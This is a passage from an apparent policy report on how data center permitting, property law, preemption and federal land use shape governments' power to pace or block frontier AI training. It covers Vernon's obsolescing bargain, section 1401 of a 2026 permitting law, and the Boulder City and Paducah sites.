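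In 2025 Anthropic argued for faster data center permits, and in 2026 it argued for a government power to block training. The two positions are consistent if control over AI doesn't depend on control over buildings. They also suit Anthropic, which needs more data centers and might find mandatory testing easier to bear than a smaller rival would. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the company's confidential draft bill would allow the government to block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government might seldom be able to use this power because the threshold is so high.

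Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. These steps show that a company can slow its training while its data centers keep operating, but Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

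Congress had not adopted any such powers by early December 2026. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Steven Cohen, a Columbia professor quoted by Stanton, expects Trump to veto any regulation that Democrats pass. Without waiting for Congress, legislators behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

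### Where buildings still matter

A government that can block training needs a rule for when to do so. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on a model's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in response, but pointed out that the measure leaves out the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit. Regulators would need access to the models themselves to notice, because metering a data center would not reveal the change.

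Limits on compute would be easier to check. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls these "input limits" and thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, though fairly easy to game. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Auditors inside the companies would check that they did. The group thinks the government would need very little preparation to start requiring companies to slow down, though preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

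A later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and would cap the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company discloses that it uses 64% of its compute for such research and 19% for serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by about a year. The estimate depends heavily on uncertain forecasts, but the proposal shows how a government could slow research without closing any data centers.

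It also shows that new construction can offset a cap on research compute. A 15% cap would cut that company's research compute to less than a quarter of its previous level. But if the company's total compute then grew a little more than fourfold, 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the old one. A government that speeds up construction would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, or limit total compute, to keep research compute from growing. It could limit the total by refusing sites, which would work much better alongside a rule on how companies use their chips than it does alone.

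Leicht also warns that if nobody prepares a careful way to slow AI down, frightened politicians will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two. Control over sites and electricity could then matter simply because it was available. That is a reason to keep some way of shutting off a large data center, and to write down in advance who may order a shutdown and on what grounds. It is a much weaker reason to keep every environmental review, since a review ends before the machines are switched on.

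## Can a later government change the terms once a data center is built?

Once a data center is running, the government can no longer refuse to let it be built, and the company can no longer put it somewhere else. Economists who studied foreign investment in the twentieth century asked which of these losses matters more, and at first concluded that the government's bargaining position improves over time.

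### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon gave the best-known version of this answer in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and the countries that host them. His main examples were mines and oil fields. Before a company digs, nobody knows how good the ore is, and the company can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes and few conditions. If the mine succeeds, the risk that justified those terms is gone. The company can't move its shafts and railways, and local officials have learned how profitable the business is. When the government asks for more, the company usually pays, because leaving would cost more. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original deal starts to go out of date as soon as the company has kept its side.

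Chile's copper industry followed the pattern closely. The American companies Anaconda and Kennecott paid rising taxes after the Second World War, then sold majority stakes in their main mines to the state in the late 1960s. In 1971, Chile's Congress voted to nationalise the mines. Companies that expect such treatment ask for protection before they invest, such as a *stabilization clause*, which exempts them from later changes in law or entitles them to compensation.

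The theory works less well for manufacturing. In a 1987 study of factories in developing countries, Stephen Kobrin found that governments did not reliably gain a stronger bargaining position in industries where technology changed quickly, because they still needed the company's next product. A data center resembles both a mine and a factory in such an industry. The building can't be moved, but the chips inside go out of date within a few years, and the host needs the company to keep buying new ones.

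### A $10 billion campus

An invented example shows how far bargaining power could shift. Suppose a company plans a $10 billion campus of data centers. It will spend $3 billion on things it can't move, such as foundations, buildings and the grid connection. The other $7 billion will go on chips, which would lose 40% of their value if the company moved them.

Before construction begins, the company can choose a second site in another state, where the same campus would cost $0.5 billion more. The government at the first site can therefore demand concessions worth up to $0.5 billion. If it asks for more, the company will build at the second site.

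Once the data center is built, closure would cost the company its $3 billion of fixed works and $2.8 billion of the chips' value, or $5.8 billion in total. That is more than eleven times the most the government could have demanded before construction. The actual loss would be larger, because the company would earn nothing from the chips while it moved them.

Suppose the law entitles the company to compensation of 25% to 50% of its costs if the government closes the campus without a lawful reason. For a campus that cost $10 billion, the government would owe $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

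| Situation | What closure or refusal costs the company | What the government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| After construction, no compensation | $5.8 billion | Nothing |
| After construction, 25% compensation | $3.3 billion | $2.5 billion |
| After construction, 50% compensation | $0.8 billion | $5 billion |

At the higher rate, the company has little more to lose than it had before it built anything, and the government would owe $5 billion if it carried out its threat and lost in court. Officials who saw a one-in-five chance of losing would expect to pay between $0.5 billion and $1 billion on average. They might still be deterred, since few agency heads would want to risk having to justify a $5 billion payment, even an unlikely one.

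Even if the government owed no compensation, it probably couldn't get concessions worth close to $5.8 billion. Closure, like eviction from federal land, is too drastic a threat to be fully believable. It would also reduce tax revenue, eliminate jobs and perhaps take away computing that government agencies use.

### What the company can do in return

The mining companies Vernon described were foreign and had little support among local voters, whereas American AI companies operate in their home country and spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours one national framework for AI over separate state laws, so its spending bears directly on AI regulation, not only on building permits. But the industry is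 divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

The companies' economic importance may protect them more than their donations do. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. He cautioned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other investment higher, so growth would not have been almost zero. A president who threatened to close large data centers would still have to consider the effect on growth and on people's retirement savings.

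Some local governments depend on data centers more directly. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centers provided as much as 31% of local revenue in places where the industry was well established. Despite its dependence on the industry, Loudoun County, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else in the world, ended automatic approval for new ones in March 2025. It did not try to close existing data centers, and it had good reason to protect the tax revenue they provided.

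The industry also cannot count on voters, who in November 2026 approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict large data centers. The companies probably have the most influence over technical rules that few voters follow, which could easily include AI testing requirements, and the least over new buildings that people can see from their homes.

### New chips and new buildings

The government's bargaining power falls from its peak as the chips age. After about five years, the chips in the hypothetical campus will be worth very little, and the company will have to decide where to install the next $7 billion worth. Closure would then cost it roughly the $3 billion of fixed works, or less if the buildings have aged. That is about half the cost of closure when the chips were new, but six times the advantage the site had before construction.

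At the same time, the company can more credibly threaten to put the new chips in another state and leave the old building half empty. A county that has come to rely on the tax revenue would take this threat seriously, as Kobrin's findings about fast-changing industries would suggest.

Replacing chips inside an existing building seldom requires a new permit, so a government can use the replacement to change the terms only if it has a law that applies to the chips or their use. But a company that wants another building, a larger grid connection or more turbines usually has to apply for approval, and officials can attach conditions to the new approval without changing the old one. AI companies have been expanding so quickly that a government could get this opportunity every year or two. As long as the companies still want to expand in the same place, the government has more chances to bargain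 than Vernon's theory would predict from the buildings alone.

### The wind farms behind section 1401

Most of BAAJA's limits on revoking or altering federal approvals are in section 1401, whose origins have little to do with data centers. In August 2025 the Interior Department cancelled Lava Ridge, an Idaho wind farm that the Biden administration had approved. The Trump administration also ordered fully permitted offshore wind projects to stop work. IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* describes how the government suspended the leases of existing offshore projects in December 2025, in effect cancelling them retroactively. Judges let the projects resume in early 2026, but by then the developers had paid for idle ships and crews.

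The case closest to Vernon's theory is Empire Wind, a wind project off the coast of New York. The administration stopped construction in April 2025, and the developer, Equinor, said the delay was costing it $50 million a week. A month later the administration let the work resume, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed what he called New York Governor Kathy Hochul's willingness to consider new gas pipeline capacity. Hochul denied making a deal. If there was one, the administration used a developer's sunk costs to win a concession on a separate issue. A future government would be using much the same tactic if it threatened a data center's water permit to make the owner submit an AI model for testing.

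Politicians of both parties wanted to stop this kind of pressure. In February 2026, industry groups, labor unions and environmental groups supported a draft House bill, the CERTAIN Act (Brugger 2026, *Groups mobilize in favor of bipartisan permitting bill*). Its sponsors, Democrat Scott Peters and Republican Gabe Evans, announced in April that they would introduce it. They wanted to prevent an administration from scrapping permits that an earlier one had lawfully issued (Brugger 2026, *Bipartisan House lawmakers unveil permit certainty bill*).

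Supporters disagreed about the remedy. Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms* favored compensating companies that lost an approval after committing money to it, without making them sue. Lawsuits take time, and a developer with several other applications before the same government might be afraid to bring one. But BAAJA relies on the courts. An AI company that sells services to federal agencies and wants more federal land may also hesitate to sue, so the law could protect it somewhat less in practice than on paper.

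### What section 1401 protects

The November amendment, as David Bookbinder quotes it, bars federal agencies from taking any "new action" to revoke, suspend, reopen or "materially alter" a private project's approval, including a data center's, if that approval was in effect on or after November 6, 2026. This covers older permits that were still valid on that date and all later ones. It would not revive Lava Ridge, whose approval the government cancelled more than a year before that date.

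The section also bars other actions that would interfere with a project's construction or its operation at "normal capacity". This restriction could be much broader than the first, because an agency could interfere with a project without changing any of its permits.

An agency may still act if it can show that an exception applies. The September bill allowed it to respond to fraud, a breach of the approval's terms, a court order, or a new threat that was "specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate" (quoted in Jaramillo, 2026, *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent*). An agency that failed to prove its case would owe the developer 25% to 50% of its costs.

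The sponsors revised much of this before the Senate voted. Democrats on the ENR and EPW committees, which wrote the bill, listed the changes in *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*.

| | September bill | November amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals it protects | In effect on or after September 16, 2026 | In effect on or after November 6, 2026 |
| Level of operation it protects | "Full" capacity | "Normal" capacity |
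| Threats that justify agency action | Urgent threats to life or property | Also harm to human health or the environment |
| Action under other laws | No general exception | An exception for action under "any applicable law or regulation" |
| Evidence the agency needs | "Clear and convincing" | The sponsors struck this phrase |
| Additional damages | No need to prove bad faith | Only if the developer proves bad faith |

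The Democrats listed no change to the 25% to 50% range, so it presumably remains. Without the "clear and convincing" standard, an agency probably has to show only that its version is more likely than not to be true, which is the ordinary standard in civil cases. This matters a lot for the hypothetical campus, because the amount the government should expect to pay depends on how likely it is to lose.

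Some of the November changes help developers. The sponsors added "vacate", "remand" and "reopen" to the list of restricted agency actions, and extended the section to variances and other determinations that a project needs. If a court has already blocked an agency's action against a project, the agency now needs a court order before it can take any further action. But a project qualifies for relief only once it has all the federal approvals it needs, a court must approve any settlement, and settlement money must go towards building the project.

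The exception for breaches makes the original terms of an approval unusually important. A later administration can enforce a term in the original lease, such as a requirement to test AI models, but section 1401 may stop it from adding a new one.

Section 1401 doesn't cover new approvals, since a company can't lose a permit it doesn't yet have. Section 1402 partly fills this gap by letting developers of some energy projects seek money when agencies discriminate against their type of project. In November the sponsors limited these claims to bad-faith denials, lengthened the comparison period from five years to ten, and let the government show that it had a lawful reason for the pattern. An agency could still refuse to approve power plants for data centers, but it would need to record its reasons.

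### Would unlawful approvals become permanent?

Earthjustice warned that a later administration could not withdraw a permit its predecessor had issued unlawfully. Some of the bill's defenders replied that the new administration could get a court order. In *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits* (2026), Sankar, a senior vice president at Earthjustice, doubted this would work and asked how a government would get a court to order it to undo its own decision. Someone else would have to sue. The deadline for some lawsuits over a permit issued in 2027 would have passed by 2029, and BAAJA bars courts from cancelling an approval because of a NEPA violation anyway.

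California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a coalition of other state attorneys general also objected, according to his office's *Caution, Work in Progress* (2026). After an earlier letter about the first draft, they wrote to the Senate committees on November 9 to ask for further changes. They feared "locking future administrations into maintaining unlawful authorizations" that no court had ever reviewed.

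The most detailed reply to the attorneys general came from C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported BAAJA because it expected the law to help clean energy. The group hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to write the reply, so the analysis is not independent, but it covers the text the Senate passed. The firm relied mainly on the new exception for action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", which it thought lets agencies adopt general rules and apply them to existing projects. It also thought that routine inspections and many fines would not count as altering a permit or interfering with a project. Even an order to install new pollution controls might be allowed, the firm argued, because a project's normal operation has to include obeying the law.

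This reading largely resolves the worry about future regulations, but it could undermine section 1401 itself. Agencies nearly always claim to act under some law, and the Interior Department gave legal reasons for cancelling Lava Ridge. If any such claim satisfied the exception, section 1401 would hardly protect the wind farms Congress wrote it for. Judges dislike reading an exception so broadly that nothing is left of the rule, and Arnold & Porter used a similar principle elsewhere in its memo to argue for a narrow reading of the prohibition. A court might well adopt a middle reading that lets agencies apply general rules to everyone but makes them justify any action aimed at a particular project. That would leave room for most AI regulation, which would apply to all large developers.

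Bookbinder was not reassured by the November text, because officials would have to act before knowing whether a court would agree that an exception applied. Bookbinder expected the prospect of paying billions of dollars to deter them. The lower standard of proof weakens this argument, but agencies won't know how much risk they are taking until courts have decided a few cases, and a cautious agency lawyer will probably advise against going first.

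Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) described the September bill's exemption of projects from all later rules as an oversight by the sponsors. Nat Keohane, the president of C2ES Action, conceded to Heatmap at the time that there were "legitimate legal readings of the bill that are not what was intended". The changes in November suggest that the sponsors agreed. The sponsors also added a clause stating that section 1401 does not limit any authority under any applicable law, compact or treaty. Read literally, that clause would leave agencies with every power they already had, so courts will have to reconcile it with the prohibition too.

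### Turbines that need no permit

In October, Matthew Littleton, a former Justice Department environmental lawyer, raised a hypothetical case about gas turbines that shows how hard these questions could be. Jaramillo, who writes about energy policy, worked through the details. The case concerns pollution from a data center's power supply, not AI development.

Some data centers make their own electricity with portable gas turbines, as xAI has done in Memphis. A large group of turbines currently counts as a stationary source of air pollution, so the owner needs a permit before construction. The permit sets emission limits for that site, and getting it requires computer modelling of the effects on local air and a period for public comment.

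In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made it possible to treat portable turbines as "non-road engines", the category that covers construction equipment, but only after it writes emission standards for them in a separate rule. Manufacturers would then have to build each turbine to those standards, but the data center would need no permit for the site. Later performance standards generally wouldn't apply to turbines already in service, and most states couldn't set their own emission standards for them.

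Suppose the EPA adopts the change and tells a data center's owner in writing that its turbines need no permit. Two years later, a new administration decides the category was a mistake. It can change the rule through the normal process, but can it also make this owner apply for a permit?

The September bill protected any federal determination that "additional authorizations or permits are not necessary". The letter would fit that description, even though nobody would have modelled the turbines' effects or asked the neighbours for comments, as they would have for a permit. Jaramillo concluded that the bill seemed to offer no exception for later changes in the law or its interpretation.

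Under the final law, the owner's position is weaker. On Arnold & Porter's reading, the exception for applicable laws and regulations should let the EPA adopt a new general rule and enforce it against every owner of portable turbines. The firm also thought that section 1401 protects only final decisions, and that a court was unlikely to treat an undisclosed decision as irreversible. An informal letter that the EPA never published might therefore get no protection. But the owner would have a respectable case for compensation if the EPA published a formal determination and later officials withdrew it only because they read the statute differently, without changing any rule.

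Findings about federally protected water could affect more data centers. A developer with a stream or a wet field on its land often asks the Army Corps of Engineers whether it needs a federal permit. If the Corps finds no federally protected water, that finding generally lasts five years and may be the only decision any federal agency makes about a data center on private land. Jaramillo noted that section 1401 could make such a finding hard to revise during those years, even if it proved wrong.

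Jaramillo proposed that Congress leave these findings out of section 1401, or protect them only once an agency had made them public. Arnold & Porter's interpretation would achieve part of this, but only if a court accepted it. A government interested in AI would mainly lose a reason to learn where the turbines were and how much power they produced.

### Does section 1401 reach rules on AI training?

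The dispute over section 1401 has been about pollution, energy and public land, but Bookbinder's broadest claim would also cover AI. Bookbinder argued in an October memo on the September bill that its project certainty title "limits the enforcement of all federal laws against any project with any federal permit". If so, a company with a wetlands permit for its data center might cite the permit to resist an order about the models it trains there.

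Whether that argument could succeed would depend on the order. If Congress had required developers to submit models for testing before release, enforcing that requirement would leave the chips running and every permit unchanged, so section 1401 would almost certainly not apply. The section would be slightly more likely to apply to an order to stop one training run. But the company could still use the same chips to serve customers, and the "normal capacity" of a project presumably means how much it can do, not which software it runs.

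An order to switch off half of a site's chips would be different, because it would push the site below its normal capacity. If the agency acted under an AI statute, the exception for applicable laws should protect it. If a president gave the order without such a statute, the agency would have to show an urgent threat. It might be able to do that if a model were already breaking into other companies' computers, but it would have much more trouble if its evidence were a forecast that the site's next model could be dangerous in two years.

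So section 1401 mainly restricts officials who have no direct power over AI from pressuring a company by threatening to reopen some other approval. Later officials might badly want that option if Congress failed to pass an AI law. Such threats were never a reliable tool, but a company in a hurry might have given in before a court could rule, as New York may have done over Empire Wind.

The section also binds only federal agencies. Where state law allows, a state can still revoke or tighten permits it issued, such as air permits.

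### What Congress can change, and what it might cost

A later Congress could repeal Section 1401 or pass an AI law that overrides it, because one Congress can't bind the next, a principle the Supreme Court recognised as early as 1810. But repeal would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a minority of senators could keep the protection in place for many years. The Constitution also sets some limits, which would remain even after a repeal.

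Contracts are the most important of these for data centers on federal land. Congress can pass a law that breaks the government's contracts, but the government may then have to pay. Two oil companies paid about $156 million for leases off North Carolina, and Congress later passed a law that delayed their plans to explore there. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and had to return the money. A tenant with a data center on an Air Force base could make a similar claim if a new law took away something the government had promised in the lease.

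The claim would depend on the wording of the lease. Courts are reluctant to find that the government has promised to pay for future changes in the law, and they presume that an ordinary statute is not a contract. An AI company that leased land on the usual understanding that it would obey federal law would have a weak claim if that law later required it to test its models. It would have a stronger claim if the lease froze the rules for 50 years.

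Companies without a contract could invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. A requirement to test models would leave the building and chips with nearly all their value, so the owner would very probably lose. An owner ordered to shut down a new $10 billion campus permanently would have a much better case, although the government could reply that nobody has a right to run a dangerous facility.

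A temporary halt is easier for a government to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe challenged moratoria that had stopped them from building for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that such a halt is not automatically a taking and that courts must weigh the circumstances of each case. A pause of 60 to 90 days in the use of a new AI model, like the one Dario Amodei has proposed, is far shorter and would let the company use its chips for other work.

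Under the state-law doctrine of *vested rights*, a developer who has a valid permit and has spent substantial money in good faith can usually finish the project even if the town changes its zoning. The right begins at different points in different states. In Washington State, a complete application for a building permit can be enough. In California, the developer generally needs the permit and must have done substantial work under it. In 1976, the state's highest court ruled against the Avco company, which had spent millions of dollars preparing a site but had not yet received building permits.

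A vested right normally lets an owner build on and use the property under the old zoning, but it doesn't usually exempt the owner from later health and safety laws. A town that approved a data center in 2026 probably couldn't order its removal in 2029 by rezoning the land, at least not without giving the owner years to recover its investment. The town could often still apply a new noise limit or fire code. A state could likewise require the company using the data center to report on its AI models, because permission to build doesn't exempt a company from all later laws.

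## Who holds power when states and towns are bypassed?

Section 1401 restrains only federal agencies, which leaves states and towns freer than Washington to change the terms imposed on a data center. Federal politicians have tried to bypass them by barring states from making rules about AI models, and by overriding states and towns on where data centers go and what they do to local land and water. Only the first concerns AI development itself, and Congress had not enacted such a bar by early December 2026.

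### Barring states from regulating AI

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its AI laws by turning the money down. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but Congress can still pass a similar one.

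In December 2025, after an attempt to put a ban into the annual defense bill had also failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. He threatened the states on the list with losing some broadband grants. But a president can't repeal a state law. Federal lawyers can argue that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, but it stays in force unless a judge agrees. The order could still have deterred some state legislators, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within two weeks, and Illinois adopted its audit law the following summer.

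In his order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. In the resulting framework, published in March 2026, the White House urged Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development crosses state lines, but to leave them their zoning power over AI infrastructure. It also advised against creating a new federal body to make rules for AI.

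That framework has no legal force, but it shows how preemption could eliminate a government power. If Congress had followed its advice, states would have lost their authority over how companies train and test models, and no new federal regulator would have received it. Existing agencies would have kept their powers over particular uses of AI, such as medical devices. Towns could still have rejected data centers, but they could not have regulated the models inside them.

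Two later drafts would have given the federal government more to do. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one in June. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Illinois's independent audits begin in 2028. If Congress passed such a ban early in 2027, it would last until early 2030 and could prevent the first two years of audits, unless the federal law required something equivalent.

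The Senate negotiators' September draft would have shifted power to the federal government more clearly. It would have let the government block unsafe models and, according to Stan's account of a Reuters report, required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could have challenged a blocked release in court. No state can block a model, so total public control over AI might have increased even as the states lost theirs. But the senators had not decided how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

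The state laws stand for now. They are the only American laws that require developers to report on the risks of their most advanced models, so a state that lost them would lose more control over AI development than if it lost every zoning dispute.

### The data center near Boulder City

Local control of buildings is easiest to override on federal land, where the agency that manages the land decides what happens and a town generally can't use zoning to forbid what the agency has authorised. State pollution laws usually still apply. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest, but assumed that the state could not use land-use planning to ban the mine.

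In January 2026, a developer called Townsite Solar 2 applied to lease 88 acres of city land in Boulder City, Nevada, for a data center, according to Nevada Policy's *Federal Land, Local Consequences*. It told Las Vegas Weekly, in *Boulder City residents rally against data center*, that it might apply to build on federal land next door if the city council refused. In May the city's planning commission heard more than three hours of opposition and voted no, as KTNV's *Boulder City planning commission rejects AI data center proposal* reports. On June 26 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior Department agency that manages most federal rangeland, approved the project on a nearby parcel, with an area of 88.5 acres according to the agency's notice, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*. The developer then withdrew its application to the city, according to The Nevada Independent's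 *Expletives, fear and anger*.

The option to build on federal land may have weakened Boulder City's bargaining position well before anyone used it. Solis (2026), in *Judge halts data center construction on public land*, dates the developer's request to BLM to 2025, which would mean the developer had a way around the city before negotiations began. KTNV's *Feds pause Boulder City data center project* dates the request to 2026. Either way, the city could not ask for more than the federal site would save the developer. "They had a gun to our head at all times," local restaurateur Grant Turner told the council, according to Boulder City Review's *City to appeal BLM’s data center plan*.

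BLM used a checklist, called a determination of NEPA adequacy, to find that its 2023 environmental study of a solar plant with batteries on the same parcel also covered the new project. It wrote no new study and took no public comment. The data center would need 167 megawatts, more than three times the city's peak demand.

Solis reported in July that the council had voted unanimously to appeal. The Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club also appealed. Their appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in the same department as BLM. On September 1 the board suspended the approval. Judge David Gunter called the solar plant and the data center "fundamentally dissimilar in ways that affect the environment", according to Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*.

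*Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), a note by Beatty Wozniak, a law firm that serves energy companies, reports that the board faulted BLM for giving the same construction time, "12 to 18 months", for the solar plant and the data center. The solar plant would have taken 12 months and the data center 18, and the board said the range hid a 50% increase in construction impacts. The board weighed the national priority on AI infrastructure and then applied the same test it would apply to a pipeline. In October it threw out the approval altogether, according to *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026).

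Power over this site had moved up to the federal government. BLM could have refused the project or attached conditions, and it had a legal duty to study the effects. But it lacked experience and, apparently, the inclination. Gunter noted that no BLM document had ever analysed the environmental harms of a data center. The agency's notice presents the approval as support for Trump's order to speed up data centers. BLM looked more closely only because outsiders forced it to, through a board that is not fully independent because the Interior Secretary can take a case away from it.

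The town's victory may not last. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the Boulder City Review after the September ruling that BLM could supplement its study, hold another comment period and "go forward regardless of local opposition". The developer promised a comprehensive review. BAAJA could make a second approval harder to overturn, because a court could no longer cancel it over a flawed study. The appeals board might be constrained as well, since two of the actions that section 1401 restricts, to "vacate" and to "remand", are what an appeals board does. The exception for action under any applicable law might preserve the board's power, but nobody will know until a developer tests it. The law does not protect the first Townsite approval, because the board cancelled it before the November 6 cutoff.

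Nevada also kept some power that federal ownership doesn't affect. Governor Joe Lombardo said the developer could not transfer a state tax break for its solar project to the data center. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026) reports that BLM is considering other data centers in the state. Reviewers will presumably be more careful with those. The whole dispute was about land, water, electricity and consultation, and neither the town nor BLM was in a position to ask what models anyone would train there.

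### Kentucky, Ohio and a better-equipped landlord

Opponents have fewer ways to challenge data centers on Energy Department sites. In 2026 the department announced a partnership with the energy company NextEra, the investment firm Brookfield and three utilities to build an AI campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government began enriching uranium in the 1950s. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* lists 2 gigawatts of new gas power, more than 2.5 gigawatts of batteries and over $100 billion of private investment. The generators should produce more power than the data center needs, and the surplus would go to nearby homes and businesses.

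A developer on BLM land needs a right-of-way, which brings evaluations and obligations that outsiders can contest. On Energy Department sites, developers avoid most zoning fights. These sites often have heavy transmission lines left from the Cold War, and many are already polluted, so a new building does less additional damage. Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, has introduced a bill that would close both routes by banning AI data centers on all federal land. Kentucky still has some authority over air pollution at Paducah, because a gas plant of that size would normally need a state air permit.

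As a landlord, the Energy Department is far better suited to overseeing AI than BLM or any town. It runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic to test whether models reveal weapons information. It is also leasing land in southern Ohio to SB Energy for a 10-gigawatt data center. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 1-gigawatt site, the Ohio data center could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about six hours.

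Here the bypass moves a decision from local officials who could do nothing about AI to a federal department that could do a lot. But no law requires the department to evaluate its tenants' models, and the lease requirements it published in 2025 did not mention evaluations. A later administration that wanted to evaluate the models would have the staff to do it, but the leases might not give them access.

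### State objections over water

States lost some of their power over water in early December 2026, and little of what they lost passed to anyone else. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a federal agency can't permit a project that may discharge into protected waters until the state certifies that the project will meet water quality requirements or gives up its right to decide. In 1994, in a case about a dam on Washington's Dosewallips River, the Supreme Court let the state require a minimum flow for fish, which meant the state could set conditions on the whole project and not just on what it discharged. New York used the same section in 2016 to refuse a certificate to the Constitution gas pipeline, which its developers later abandoned.

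States face two new limits. The first is BAAJA's heavier burden of proof for states that refuse. *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026), a guest post on Legal Planet, argued that the bill would needlessly take "an ax" to a key protection for rivers. The second is a separate rule that EPA (2026) issued the day before Trump signed the law. EPA had first proposed the rule in January, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026).

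The rule limits a state's review to whether the discharge itself will comply. States can no longer ask an applicant to withdraw and resubmit, which used to restart the one-year review deadline. They can change a certificate only if the project's owner agrees. They have no certification role for permits without an individual applicant, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin said some states had "weaponized" the process to block projects for reasons unrelated to water quality.

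A data center that fits a nationwide permit could fill a wetland without a state certificate, so the state has lost the power to refuse one. BAAJA's standard of proof instead shifts power to judges, who will decide, when a developer sues, whether the state's evidence was strong enough.

A later government could undo the EPA rule more easily than BAAJA, which only Congress can change. A new administration could rewrite the rule, as EPA did in 2023 when it broadened the states' role, although another rewrite would take a year or more and invite lawsuits. States can still use their own water laws to limit how much water a data center pumps, and at many sites that amount matters more than what the data center discharges.

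### Pauses, bans and refusals

Most data centers are on private land, where these federal measures hardly apply. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, found that opponents were mostly unworried about BAAJA for that reason. "We still have the power to block many destructive projects," said Mariel Nanasi, who runs a group fighting Oracle's plans in New Mexico.

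States and towns had already used that power a good deal. New York adopted a statewide moratorium in the summer of 2026, and by September both New York and Texas had full statewide blocks on data center permits, according to Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). At least fifteen other states had moratorium bills, few of which were likely to pass soon. The politics were not simply partisan, since New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, wanted a moratorium in a state with almost no data centers. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes these local pauses mostly as time for officials to write standards, not as permanent bans.

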